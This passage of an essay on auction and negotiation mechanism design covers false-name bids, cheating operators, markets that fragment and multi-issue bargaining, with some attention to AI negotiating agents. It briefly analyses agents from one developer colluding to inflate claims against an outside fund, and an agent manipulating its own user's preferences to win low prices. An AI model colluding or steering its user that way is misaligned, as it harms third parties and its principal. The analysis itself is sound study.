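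Suppose two items are for sale. A rival would pay 100 for the pair but nothing for one item alone. The agent's principal values each item at 60 and the pair at 120.

| How the agent bids | Total payment | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One name, 120 for the pair | 100 | 20 |
| Two names, 60 for one item each | 80 | 40 |
| Two names, 100 for one item each | 0 | 120 |

In the last row, each name pays nothing because the other name's bid of 100 already matches the rival's. If either name withdrew, the remaining participants' total value would still be 100. The auction treats the names as separate bidders, and neither causes a loss on its own, although together they keep out a rival willing to pay 100. Under a single name, the bidder could not have won for less than 100.

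A false name doesn't help an agent when there is only one item, because its second bid can only raise the price it pays. A fixed posted price is also safe from false names. But rules that set each trader's price from other traders' behaviour lose their protection if a trader can pose as some of the others.

Selling the two items only as a pair would also restore a price of 100 here, but it can waste value when different people want the items. If two bidders each valued one item at 80, selling only the pair would give it to the rival for whom it is worth 100, losing 60 of the possible gains. Verifying identities is another remedy, but bidders would give up some privacy, and related companies may still qualify as separate bidders. An entry fee would have to exceed 60 per name to make bidding under two names unprofitable in this example. But the same agent gains only 20 by bidding honestly under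 one name, so a fee that high would keep it out of the auction.

### An operator who invents bids

Bidders also have to trust whoever runs the auction. Suppose an agent bids $100 in a second-price auction, wins, and is billed $99. The second-highest bid may have been $99, or it may have been $70 and the operator overstated it. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study this kind of cheating, in which everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation.

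Auction operators sometimes break their own rules. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. A trade newsletter reported in 2017 that some online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. Operators of other markets have similar opportunities. For example, a middleman who takes a 10% commission on a seller's posted price can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

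Such cheating gives bidders a reason to misreport again. If they expect the operator to raise the price to just below the winning bid, the winner in effect pays their own bid, as in a first-price auction. Bidders then do better to bid below their values, and an agent's visible disposition can again change what its rivals bid.

Akbarpour and Li call an auction *credible* if the operator cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. They consider auctions that maximise expected revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. If such an auction uses a single round of sealed bids, it cannot be both strategy-proof and credible.

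| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows the price, which is their own bid. In an ascending auction, an operator who invents a bid risks losing the sale. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the item is worth nothing to the seller, and the last rival drops out at 60. The operator can sell at 60, or pretend that the rival is still bidding and let the price rise to 70. The remaining bidder's value is between 60 and 100, so they will stay until 70 with probability 3/4. Pretending therefore earns the operator 52.50 on average, less than the 60 from selling immediately.

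This works only with the right reserve price, which is 50 in the example. If bidding started at zero and the last rival left at 30, the operator could pretend that a rival was still bidding until the price reached 50. The remaining bidder would stay in with probability 5/7, so the operator would expect 35.70 from cheating, compared with 30 from selling honestly. A reserve of 50 removes this temptation because the operator already refuses to sell for less.

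The ascending auction also reduced bidding errors by language-model agents in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. But it takes several rounds of communication, which is too slow for some advertising auctions that have to finish within milliseconds. The first-price auction is fast, but it rewards misreporting and is not always credible. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows her own cost, even the best first-price auction loses its credibility, while the ascending auction can keep it.

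If all bidders announced their bids publicly and simultaneously, the operator could not misstate them. But colluding bidders could then monitor one another more easily, and a threatening agent could see exactly how high it can bid against a rival without winning.

### Leaving the market

All these rules also assume that people use the marketplace. Voluntary participation ensures that nobody does worse than by not trading, but traders may do better elsewhere. Peivandi and Vohra (2021), in *Instability of Centralized Markets*, argue that centralised markets inevitably split into several venues except in special circumstances.

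Suppose a platform has fixed a price of $60 for one buyer and one seller, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. A competitor offers to pay the seller $49.50, charge the buyer $50.50 and keep the $1 difference. If either declines, both return to the platform.

Any buyer who values the item at more than $50.50 prefers the competitor's price. A seller who would part with the item for nothing can infer that a buyer who accepts the invitation values it at $50.50 or more, and so has an 81% chance of accepting $60 on the platform. She can expect about $48.50 there, compared with a certain $49.50 from the competitor, so she leaves as well. Sellers with limits up to about $5 do the same.

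The condition in Peivandi and Vohra's 2017 draft implies that only a price of $50 is safe from such offers in this example. This is also the fixed price that did well earlier, but an operator needs to know the distribution of values to find it. The draft shows that every strategy-proof rule without randomness or subsidies, if chosen without this knowledge, would lose some traders under some distributions. A competitor can profit from attracting these traders, though the profit shrinks as the number of traders grows.

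Markets with bargaining can lose traders too. In the usual equilibrium of the double auction, a buyer who values an item at $60 and a seller with a limit of $40 don't trade because those amounts are less than $25 apart. In another example from the draft, a competitor attracts such traders by offering to pay sellers about $47 and charge buyers about $53, though each trade has only a 7/12 chance of going through. That risk keeps away buyers with high values and sellers with low limits, who do better in the double auction.

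Stubborn traders have their own reason to leave a fixed-price market. The earlier calculations, which assume values spread evenly between 0 and 1, give the following expected profits.

| Where they trade | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Price fixed at 1/2 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Double auction, neither tough | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Double auction, only the seller tough | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| Double auction, both tough | 0.054 | 0.054 |

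A tough seller prefers to bargain with a soft buyer, but the buyer prefers the platform's fixed price. If he can buy the same thing from someone else on the platform, he has no reason to follow her off it. If she is the only supplier and refuses to join, he gets 0.051 by bargaining with her and nothing otherwise, so he follows. She is now stubborn about where they trade instead of the price. A strategy-proof rule cannot make this refusal unprofitable, because the rule applies only to those who take part.

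The figures also suggest that a fixed-price market is most vulnerable to losing traders when agents elsewhere bargain softly, since both sides then earn more by bargaining. As more agents outside the platform bargain hard, both sides prefer the fixed price again. That could bring traders back, unless suppliers with no competitors keep the others away.

People may also avoid a central market for more ordinary reasons. In *Centralizing Over-the-Counter Markets?*, Wittwer and Allen studied trading in Canadian government bonds, where investors usually deal with intermediaries who charge a markup. They estimate that many investors would not use a central platform even if they could, because it is costly, attracts little competition for their business and doesn't offer the relationships they value. They also find that moving trade to a platform can lower welfare if competition there is too weak.

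To keep stubborn traders in, someone would therefore have to make participation a condition of trading. A government can do this by buying only through auctions, and a large company can do the same with suppliers that need its business. Neither can easily compel a supplier that has no competitors. A regulator could require a whole industry to use one venue, but it would also have to stop traders from settling terms privately and using the venue only to record the deal. Compulsory participation would make it possible to fund the subsidies discussed earlier by charging traders, some of whom would refuse to pay voluntarily. But it would also protect a dishonest or greedy operator. In the trade-reduction example where the operator kept 882 of the 900 units of gain, the main check on it was that traders could leave.

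## Why the guarantees fail in multi-issue negotiation

The guarantees described so far mostly concern one item and its price, but business contracts usually settle several terms, such as delivery times, warranties and service levels. Strategy-proofness is much harder to achieve when the two sides must agree on many terms, even if nobody makes threats, colludes or leaves the market.

### A contract with three optional terms

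Suppose a buyer and a supplier have agreed on a basic contract and are considering three additions. The value of each addition to the buyer and its cost to the supplier do not depend on whether the contract includes the others.

| Term | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the supplier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Warranty | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Support | 30 | 35 | −5 |

The VCG mechanism can handle this. Both sides report their figures, and the deal includes every term that the buyer values at more than its cost to the supplier. With truthful reports, the deal includes delivery and warranty, for a total gain of 50. The buyer pays 60, the supplier's cost of providing both, and the supplier receives 110, their value to the buyer. Each side makes a profit of 50, but an outside fund must cover the difference of 50 between the two payments, an amount equal to the deal's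 total gain.

Stubbornness doesn't raise the supplier's profit here. If she claims that fast delivery costs her 65, the mechanism drops it. She then receives 50 for a warranty that costs her 20, and her profit falls from 50 to 30. If she exaggerates less and claims 55, the mechanism keeps delivery and still pays her 110. Her profit stays at 50, but the buyer pays 15 more.

The buyer and supplier can both gain at the fund's expense by misreporting their values. Suppose the buyer claims that fast delivery is worth 160 to him, and the supplier claims that it costs her nothing. The mechanism now charges him 20 and pays her 210. His true profit rises to 90 and hers to 150, and the fund loses 190. Larger claims would increase that loss.

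Neither side gains from its own lie. The buyer's exaggeration raises what the supplier is paid, and the supplier's understatement lowers what the buyer pays. Strategy-proofness still holds for each agent separately, but two agents that meet often, or that come from the same developer, can easily exchange such favours. An operator looking for stubborn agents would miss them, because both lies make the agents look unusually accommodating.

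The contract example needs a subsidy, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would suggest. It also assumes that the parties can pay each other, that each can value every package of terms without the other's information, that both will deliver what they promise, and that someone has listed the possible terms in advance. Real negotiations often violate these assumptions.

### Bargaining without money

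Some negotiators cannot use payments to settle their differences. Two departments of the same company may have no way to pay each other, and a purchasing agent's principal may have already fixed the price.

Suppose two companies must choose a city where they will settle any disputes. The first prefers London, then Singapore, then Geneva. The second prefers Singapore, then London, then Geneva. Each submits a ranking, which gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. The city with the most points wins, and ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet.

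With truthful rankings, London and Singapore get three points each, and London wins the tie. But each company can pretend to rank the other's favourite last.

| | Second company truthful | Second company ranks London last |
|---|---|---|
| First company truthful | London | Singapore |
| First company ranks Singapore last | London | Geneva |

The second company gains by lying if the first is truthful. If the first company knows that the second will lie, it does best to stay truthful and accept Singapore, because if both lie they get Geneva. If the second company knows that the first always ranks Singapore last, it does best to accept London. A company therefore gains by being visibly stubborn, as it does in haggling over a price, but if both are stubborn they end up with Geneva, the city both like least.

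A different scoring system would not solve this. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three outcomes are possible, chance plays no part, and participants may rank the outcomes in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is a *dictatorship*, in which the same participant's ranking always decides.

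Gibbard's theorem applies beyond voting because he proved it as part of a more general result about games. It also rules out any scheme of offers and counter-offers, however long, that would give every participant a best strategy regardless of what the others do. The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes, and most multi-issue negotiations have far more, since three yes-or-no terms already allow eight contracts.

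Tossing a coin to decide which company chooses the city would be strategy-proof, but it would ignore how strongly each company feels. The winner might impose a city that it only slightly prefers and the other can hardly accept.

The handbook chapter *Barriers to manipulation in voting* states that the theorem applies when preferences are unrestricted. Payments help by restricting preferences, since everyone prefers to pay less for the same contract. The VCG mechanism relies on this restriction, and also on each side being able to state the value of every term in money. An agent whose user has only told it that a warranty matters more than fast delivery can't supply those values.

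### Packages that multiply with the number of issues

In the contract example, three figures from each side were enough because the value of each term didn't depend on the others. But terms often affect one another. A warranty, for example, may be worth little without a support team to handle claims. Each side then needs a value for every combination of terms. With L terms, there are 2^L − 1 combinations of at least one term, which is 7 for three terms, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

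Asking fewer questions can't avoid this in general. Nisan and Segal (2006) show in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that when two participants divide L items between them, any procedure that always finds the most valuable division must, in the worst case, exchange as much information as one side's complete list of values. A contract with optional terms has the same structure, because each term either goes to the buyer or stays with the supplier, who then saves its cost.

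Suppose every package costs the supplier exactly what it is worth to the buyer, except for one that is worth a dollar more than it costs. That package is the only worthwhile deal, but nothing about the others reveals which one it is. A procedure that doesn't compare value and cost for every package could therefore miss it.

This holds even if both sides are honest. Settling for less than the best outcome doesn't solve the problem either. Choosing the better of all the terms or none always achieves at least half of the highest possible total value, which includes the costs that the supplier avoids. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing any more than half requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of terms. For some probability distributions of values, the average communication needed to improve on the all-or-nothing choice also grows exponentially.

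In 2006 they described a billion numbers as more than any human or machine could communicate. Computers can now send that many easily, but each additional term still doubles how many are needed. By their formula, guaranteeing more than half of the value takes at least 155 million bits (about 19 megabytes) for 30 terms and nearly 15,000 terabytes for 60. Someone must also work out what each package is worth to the principal.

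Some negotiations are much easier. If the two sides are dividing identical units and care only about how many they get, L numbers describe one side's values exactly, and far less information gives a close approximation. One price per item is enough if the items are substitutes, meaning a higher price for one never makes a participant want less of another. Terms that are useful only together are not substitutes.

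Operators can also use a shortcut that finds a good contract without considering every package, but the mechanism may then no longer be strategy-proof. The proof that the VCG mechanism is strategy-proof relies on it always choosing the package with the highest total reported gain. Suppose the costs in the example stay the same and delivery is still worth 60 to the buyer, but a warranty and support are now worth 10 each on their own and 120 together. The operator adds one term at a time, always the one that increases the gain most, and stops when no single term would increase it. As before, the buyer pays the supplier's reported cost.

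If the buyer tells the truth, the operator adds delivery and then stops, because neither a warranty nor support alone is worth its cost. The buyer's profit is 20. If he claims that a warranty alone is worth 50 to him, the operator adds the warranty first, then support, then delivery. He pays 95 for terms worth 180 to him and makes a profit of 85. This particular lie leads to a better contract, but because truthful reporting is no longer always best, the argument against stubborn reports no longer applies.

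### When the other side knows what a term is worth

The buyer may also be unable to value a term without information that only the supplier has. A warranty is worth more on a machine that often breaks down, and the supplier knows better than the buyer how often that happens.

Suppose each percentage point of the machine's failure rate adds 5 to the warranty's value to the buyer and 2 to the supplier's cost. At the true rate of 10%, the warranty is worth 50 and costs 20, as before. If the supplier claims the rate is 14%, the VCG mechanism calculates a value of 70 and a cost of 28. It pays her 70 instead of 50, so her profit on the warranty rises from 30 to 50. Her claim changes the buyer's estimated value, which determines her payment. Strategy-proofness required that her report have no such influence.

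Designers can sometimes repair the mechanism by aiming for a weaker guarantee, *ex post* incentive compatibility, under which reporting truthfully is best for each participant whatever information the others have, as long as the others report truthfully too. The generalised Vickrey auctions mentioned earlier can achieve this, usually assuming that a single number captures each participant's private information. But a supplier may know both how often the machine fails and what a repair costs her. The failure rate matters to both sides and the repair cost only to her, so one number can't capture everything relevant.

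*The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer‐ter‐Vehn and colleagues, 2006) covers cases where participants have several pieces of private information and their values depend on one another's information. It proves that, apart from coincidental special cases, the only rules without randomness that meet even the weaker standard are those that always choose the same outcome, whether or not payments are allowed. In a contract negotiation, such a rule would give everyone the same standard contract, whatever they report.

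The proof shows that a rule can respond to reports only if certain rates of exchange between pieces of information are the same for all participants. For the supplier, a slightly higher failure rate might be equivalent to a certain rise in the cost of a repair. A buyer who never pays for repairs would have the same rate only by coincidence. The theorem does not apply to some special cases, including the private values assumed in earlier examples.

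Ordinary auctions also escape the theorem, for a reason that doesn't extend to contracts. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, explains that the theorem assumes at least two participants care about the difference between any two outcomes. In an auction with two bidders, the first doesn't care whether the second gets the item or it goes unsold. Bikhchandani uses this to construct an auction that meets the weaker standard even when bidders have several kinds of information, but the item stays unsold when the two highest values are close together.

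A buyer and a supplier, however, both care about almost every difference between contracts. For example, faster delivery helps the buyer but is harder for the supplier. Two-party negotiation over several terms therefore fits the theorem's assumptions better than most auctions do. Requiring truth-telling to be the best strategy only on average would not restore full efficiency. Bikhchandani cites a 2001 result by Jehiel and Moldovanu that every equilibrium is inefficient, except in special cases, when participants' information is independent but has several dimensions and affects others' values.

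Shared information gives visible stubbornness another advantage. If a supplier refuses to offer a warranty, the buyer may suspect that the machine is unreliable and offer less for it. But if the buyer knows that the supplier's agent refuses warranties on every machine it sells, he learns nothing from the refusal. A supplier whose machine is unreliable therefore has a reason to use an agent known for always refusing warranties.

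### Terms that nobody can verify

A mechanism that chooses a contract term can't ensure that the supplier delivers what the buyer expected. Suppose the contract in the first example promises "reasonable support". The buyer expects a team of engineers, which would be worth 30 to him and cost the supplier 35. The supplier plans to provide an automated help page, which would be worth 5 to him and cost her 10. No court or platform could establish that this falls short of the promise.

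The buyer reports 30 and the supplier reports 10, so the VCG mechanism includes support. The buyer pays 10 for support worth 5 to him, while the supplier receives 30 for support that costs her 10. Strategy-proofness can't prevent this outcome, because both reports were accurate but described different services. The supplier reported the cost of her version of support, and the buyer reported the value of the service he expected.

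A buyer who has learned from this would report only 5, and the mechanism would leave support out. That protects him, but it also excludes a conscientious supplier who could provide the engineers for 25 and cannot prove that she will. The two sides then lose a worthwhile term even though neither was stubborn.

If only some terms are verifiable, an agent can concede on those and hold out for vague wording on the rest. A supplier's agent might accept a price cut of 10 in exchange for replacing "a reply within four hours" with "a prompt reply", if the change saves the supplier 20. Someone measuring toughness by price alone would see a concession, even though the supplier gains 10 overall.

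### Options that appear during the talks

The definition of strategy-proofness compares different reports about the same set of outcomes. In an open-ended negotiation, the parties also influence what that set contains.

Suppose an operator wants to avoid both subsidies and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It lets the supplier draft a list of optional terms, then asks both sides whether they accept the draft at a fixed price of 75. Each draft has only two possible outcomes, and answering truthfully is always best. But the supplier chooses which draft to propose, and two of the possible drafts would satisfy both sides.

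| Draft | Buyer's profit | Supplier's profit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and warranty | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Warranty and support | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The supplier proposes the warranty and support. The buyer accepts because they are worth 80 to him, but the total gain is half of what it could have been. The supplier is stubborn in what she puts in the draft. A test that compared answers with true values would not detect this, because neither side has given a false answer.

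The buyer can now gain by being stubborn too. If his agent is known to refuse any draft that leaves him a profit below 30, the supplier does best to offer delivery and warranty, since a profit of 15 is better for her than none. His profit rises from 5 to 35. His stubbornness also happens to double the total gain here. But if his agent insisted on a profit of 40, no draft would satisfy both sides, and they would not agree on any additions.

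The yes-or-no question is strategy-proof only for a fixed draft, but here the draft depends on the buyer's disposition, just as the buyer's bid depended on the seller's toughness in the double auction.

An operator could try to prevent this by writing the list of terms itself, but negotiators also think of new terms as they talk. The supplier might realise she could keep spare stock in the buyer's warehouse, which would be cheaper for her than fast delivery and almost as useful to him. No report can cover this option until somebody mentions it. Because the price is fixed, she gains by suggesting an idea that lowers her costs. If an idea would benefit the buyer but raise her costs, she can keep quiet without misreporting anything.

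Under the VCG mechanism, the supplier would have no reason to keep quiet about possible terms, because each side's profit equals the total gain, and a longer list of options can only raise that. But she could profit by taking terms out of the basic contract and offering them as options. Suppose the basic contract includes protective packaging, which costs her 5 and is worth 40 to the buyer. If she can make it optional without lowering the basic price, the mechanism will choose it, charge the buyer 5 and pay her 40. The buyer gets the same goods as before, while she is 40 better off at the expense of the buyer and the fund.

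Selection can therefore favour agents that are good at drafting lists, even under rules that make false reports unprofitable.

### Whether AI agents can widen the choice of rules

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more hopeful about what AI agents could do for market design. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a book chapter forthcoming in 2026, they argue that many good market rules have gone largely unused because it takes people too much effort to state their preferences in enough detail. Deferred acceptance, for example, requires each participant to rank every possible partner. Job and dating platforms mostly use simpler recommendation systems, which can direct everyone to the same few candidates.

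An AI agent could produce such a ranking from a written description of what its user wants, and could also learn from the user's choices. In one of the chapter's examples, a home buyer keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks, and an assistant infers that the buyer likes light and green space, which the buyer never mentioned. Employers and job seekers could then use a central matching procedure with thousands of options, because detailed preferences would be easy to collect.

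Nisan and Segal concluded that choosing among so many packages requires enormous amounts of communication unless preferences are known in advance to belong to some limited class. A user's instructions may define such a class. If 500 words determine how an agent values any package, an operator that runs the same model needs only those 500 words to calculate all billion values for a contract with 30 terms. The operator would still have to search for the best package, and the values would be only as good as the model's reading of the instructions.

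Agents can misjudge what their users want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that users can't specify every unusual case and that agents may misinterpret what users do specify. They also warn that small errors can grow when preferences have many dimensions. They expect agents to represent a home seller, who mostly cares about price and speed, more easily than a buyer, who may care about dozens of features. By the same reasoning, agents should handle a simple purchase better than a contract with many interacting terms.

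In a published comment on the chapter, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild argues that an agent's failure to infer preferences often isn't the agent's fault. People's preferences can be vague, hidden even from themselves, or still changing, and an agent may be most useful in helping people work them out. He also thinks critics should compare agents with what people would manage on their own rather than with an all-knowing ideal.

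By that standard, an agent with a rough idea of its user's preferences may still negotiate a better contract than the user would. But strategy-proofness assumes that each participant has a true value to report. If the user decides how much a warranty is worth during a conversation with the agent, the agent can influence that decision. A developer who rewards agents for low prices might end up with one that talks its users out of wanting things. Such an agent would be stubborn even though it faithfully reports its users' stated values. Rothschild notes that misalignment between agent and user becomes much more serious when the agent can negotiate and commit to a deal than when it only searches for options.

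Agents may also ease some of the other difficulties. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to be able to send and receive money and to negotiate over purchases too small to be worth a person's time. Negotiators who now trade favours because payments are too much trouble could then use money, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would no longer apply to them. Agents could also check at low cost whether a supplier keeps her promises, although this would help much more with a promise to reply within four hours than with a promise to give sound advice.

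Making preferences easier to elicit doesn't help parties who can't pay each other. The companies choosing a city already knew their own rankings, but they could gain by lying about them. Easier elicitation also doesn't protect an outside fund from two agents that inflate their claims together.

The same is true when one side has information that the other needs. The supplier knows her machine's failure rate but gains by misstating it. The chapter's proposals for digital credentials suggest a partial solution, since a repair log certified by a third party would leave her less room to lie. But no log can verify her private estimate of how a new model will perform.

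Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that consumers' agents may withhold information to get better prices. They also describe a commitment that could limit some kinds of silence. A job applicant may hesitate to ask about maternity leave because the question itself reveals something, but it reveals nothing if both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question. In a supply negotiation, agents could likewise go through a standard checklist of terms, so that asking about penalties for late delivery wouldn't suggest that the buyer expects delays. A checklist would make it harder to leave out a familiar term, but it can't include an option that one agent finds during the talks and doesn't disclose.

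## Partial remedies for multi-issue negotiation

Negotiators who disagree about many terms can concede one in return for another. The impossibility results make a strategy-proof rule for such negotiations unlikely, but some rules use these trades to make stubbornness less profitable, and others limit the damage it does.

### Rationing strong claims

Suppose two companies that can't pay each other disagree about ten issues, and each issue has to go one company's way or the other's. Winning an issue is worth 3 to a company if it matters a lot and 1 if it matters little, and both are equally likely. Ideally, the company that cares more would win. But if an operator asks how much each issue matters, both agents will always claim 3, because a false claim carries no penalty. The operator then has to toss a coin for every issue. The winner's value averages 2, so the ten issues yield 20 on average.

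*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005; final version 2007) proposes limiting how often each side can make a strong claim. Here, each agent would have to mark exactly five issues as important, the average number for a company. If only one agent marks an issue, its company wins that issue. Otherwise a coin toss decides. Suppose each company has five important issues and its agent marks those. On average, three quarters of the issues are important to at least one company, and each of these goes to a company that cares a lot about it. The average value is therefore ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.5 per issue, or 25 in total.

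Exaggerating about one issue now means giving up a mark on another. A mark raises the chance of winning an issue by one half, from zero to one half if the other agent has marked it too, and from one half to certainty if not. That increase is worth 1.5 on an important issue and 0.5 on an unimportant one, so moving a mark from an important issue to an unimportant one lowers the company's payoff by 1 on average.

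This holds whatever the other agent marks, so with two levels of importance and a fixed quota, marking the most important issues is a dominant strategy. Rationing therefore removes the entire gain from stubbornness in this example. Even if an agent always marks the same five issues and its rival knows this, the rival still does best to mark the issues that matter most to its own company.

Companies will not always have exactly five important issues. One with seven has to leave two unmarked, and one with three has to mark two that matter little. Allowing for this, the expected total is about 23.8, three quarters of the way from 20 to 25. With a hundred issues, the rule gets 92% of the way. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of forced misstatements shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K for K issues. In a 2022 *Comment* on the paper, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel had to loosen one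 of its bounds, but the theorem still holds. For bargaining between a buyer and a seller, Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined rule whose losses shrink exponentially.

The method also applies to prices. In another of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, a seller and a buyer trade many goods, and each side has five possible values for a good, all equally likely. Each must report every value for exactly a fifth of the goods. A good changes hands if the buyer's report is higher, at a price halfway between the two reports. If they traded only one good, the seller could gain by overstating her value, as in the double auction. With the quota, a seller who overstates her value for one good has to understate her value for another, which she may then sell too cheaply.

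The quota gives a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness. Being as truthful as the quota allows is an equilibrium, and with many goods it gives an agent nearly its intended average gain whatever the other side does. The intended outcome is efficient, so a stubborn opponent could get more than its own share only if the truthful agent got less. The gain from stubbornness therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of goods grows.

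To set the quota, the operator must know in advance how often each value occurs. A company that usually cares about eight issues in ten would do badly with five marks. Values must also be independent across issues and between the two sides, and the value of one issue must not depend on how the others are settled. If one side's information affects the other's values, as with the machine's failure rate, an almost truthful equilibrium still exists, but there may be others that are far from truthful.

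Someone also has to control the list of issues. If it contained ten extra items that neither company cared about, each agent would have ten marks and could use them all on the real issues. Coin tosses would again decide everything, and the total would fall back to 20.

Participation must also be all or nothing. A seller might happen to value every good highly, and the quota would then force her to sell some at a loss. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let either side reject the entire set of trades after seeing the results. They don't let it reject individual trades, because in some settings an agent could then lie selectively and cancel the trades that turned out badly.

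Two departments that deal with each other every week could apply the same rule to their decisions over a set period. An agent that used up its strong claims would have none left until the period ended. This works if both sides care nearly as much about later decisions as about earlier ones. Otherwise an agent would be tempted to use its claims early.

The departments might also want to renegotiate afterwards. One may have lost an important issue that it could not mark and won a trivial one, and the other may be glad to swap. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, find that when people with private information negotiate over several things, the best rules that reward honesty usually leave some deals that both sides would like to change. But if agents expect to renegotiate, marks no longer determine who gets what, and an agent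 may lose nothing by misplacing one.

### Offers for the whole deal

Negotiators can sometimes reach the best deal without an operator who knows how often each value occurs. In *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016), they do so in every equilibrium if they know enough about the deal's total worth and can make a wide enough range of offers, including offers for whole packages.

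In an example adapted from *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2018), both sides know that the best deal is worth 70, but neither knows the other's figures for individual items.

| Item | Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| D | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The seller can state her costs and offer to accept any package that leaves her a profit of 35. The buyer then picks A, B and D, pays 75 and also gains 35. If she claimed that D cost her 10, the best package would appear to give them a combined gain of only 60. The buyer knows it should be 70, so he could tell her figures were wrong.

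Pricing each item separately works less well. Suppose a seller has two items that cost her nothing. The buyer values one at 50 and the other at 10, but the seller doesn't know which is which. She can sell the pair for 30. Asking 10 for each item earns her only 20. If she asks 30 for each, the buyer buys only the one he values at 50, and the sale of the other is delayed or lost. Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, prove that every equilibrium is inefficient when the parties negotiate each good separately. Their laboratory experiments support the theory that people can trade efficiently if the protocol allows rich enough offers.

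Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, also found in the laboratory that offers on combinations of issues were critical for reaching agreement. Giving people more information about each other's values and costs did not make bargaining more efficient overall. With more information, they agreed more often when the possible gains were small, but took more risks and disagreed about what was fair when the gains were large.

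*Who Should Know What?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with language-model agents, though they bargain over only one good. It varies what the agents learn about each other and groups the negotiations by whether the possible gain is small, medium or large. Its averages come from ten negotiations of each size, which is enough to detect only large differences.

Whole-deal offers don't stop the seller from openly demanding 45 of the 70. Once both sides know the total, they are haggling over how to divide it, and toughness can pay as before. Liang and Xu use the standard theory of alternating offers as a benchmark for this case. If the seller makes the first offer, her share of the gains is

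(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_B δ_S)

where δ_S and δ_B are the seller's and buyer's patience on the scale described earlier. If both figures are 0.7, she gets 41 of the 70. If her agent visibly bargains as though hers were 0.9, she gets 57. If both agents do the same, she gets 37 and the buyer 33.

In each case, the theory predicts immediate agreement on the best package, so the total stays at 70. Whole-deal offers therefore keep stubbornness from shrinking the total, though the stubborn agent still takes a larger share. In Liang and Xu's experiments, by contrast, the agents had private information about demand, so a tough offer could still delay or prevent a deal.

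### A mediator for terms that interact

Rationing can't deal with terms that affect one another's value. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) simulated contracts with 100 optional clauses. Each pair of clauses in the contract raised or lowered an agent's payoff by a random amount. About 10³⁰ contracts were possible, too many for either agent to compare. A mediator started with a random contract and repeatedly proposed adding or removing one clause, and both agents voted on each change.

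One type of agent, the *hill-climber*, accepted a change only if it improved on the last contract that both agents had accepted. It voted honestly but stubbornly, refusing every temporary loss, even one that could lead to a better contract later. The other type, the *annealer*, accepted a loss of size ΔU with probability e^(−ΔU/T). The "temperature" T fell over time, so the annealer made many concessions early and few towards the end.

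The table shows how close the final contract came to the best possible one for the agent in each row, where 1 is the best.

| | Other agent is a hill-climber | Other agent is an annealer |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climber | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Annealer | 0.51 | 0.84 |

An agent does better as a hill-climber whatever the other agent does, but two hill-climbers do worse than two annealers. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the double auction. It arises here because the clauses interact. Two hill-climbers achieved about 87% of the highest possible joint payoff when the clauses interacted and 98% when they didn't.

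Klein and colleagues also tried a tit-for-tat agent, which starts as an annealer and becomes a hill-climber if its opponent turns out to be one. It needs several hundred proposals to recognise a hill-climber, but the agents secure 40% to 60% of the final joint payoff in the first hundred. On the scale used in this test, a hill-climber earned 500 against a tit-for-tat agent, while two tit-for-tat agents earned 550 each.

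A lone hill-climber would therefore do badly in a population of tit-for-tat agents. But annealers also earn 550 there, so their share can grow by chance. A hill-climber earns 700 against an annealer, so by these figures selection would favour hill-climbers again once annealers made up more than a quarter of the population. Klein and colleagues did not simulate selection, but the pattern resembles the earlier cases where drift removed the opponents that had stopped stubborn agents from spreading.

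One partial remedy is to have the mediator accept temporary losses. The agents remain hill-climbers, but the mediator sometimes builds on a contract that one or both have rejected, and does so less often over time. Each agent also labels its votes strong or weak, and a strong acceptance overrides a weak rejection. When the agents label their votes honestly, the joint payoff averages about 99% of the maximum.

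An agent could exploit this rule by labelling all its votes strong. Klein and colleagues successfully countered this by keeping a running count of the changes each agent had won over the other's objection, and never letting either get more than three ahead. Requiring only that the two counts be equal by the end did not work. Limiting the number of strong votes also failed, because a low limit threw away useful information and a high one let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end.

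| Agent's behaviour | Payoff without the running limit | Payoff with it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, against a truthful agent | 0.84 | 0.84 |
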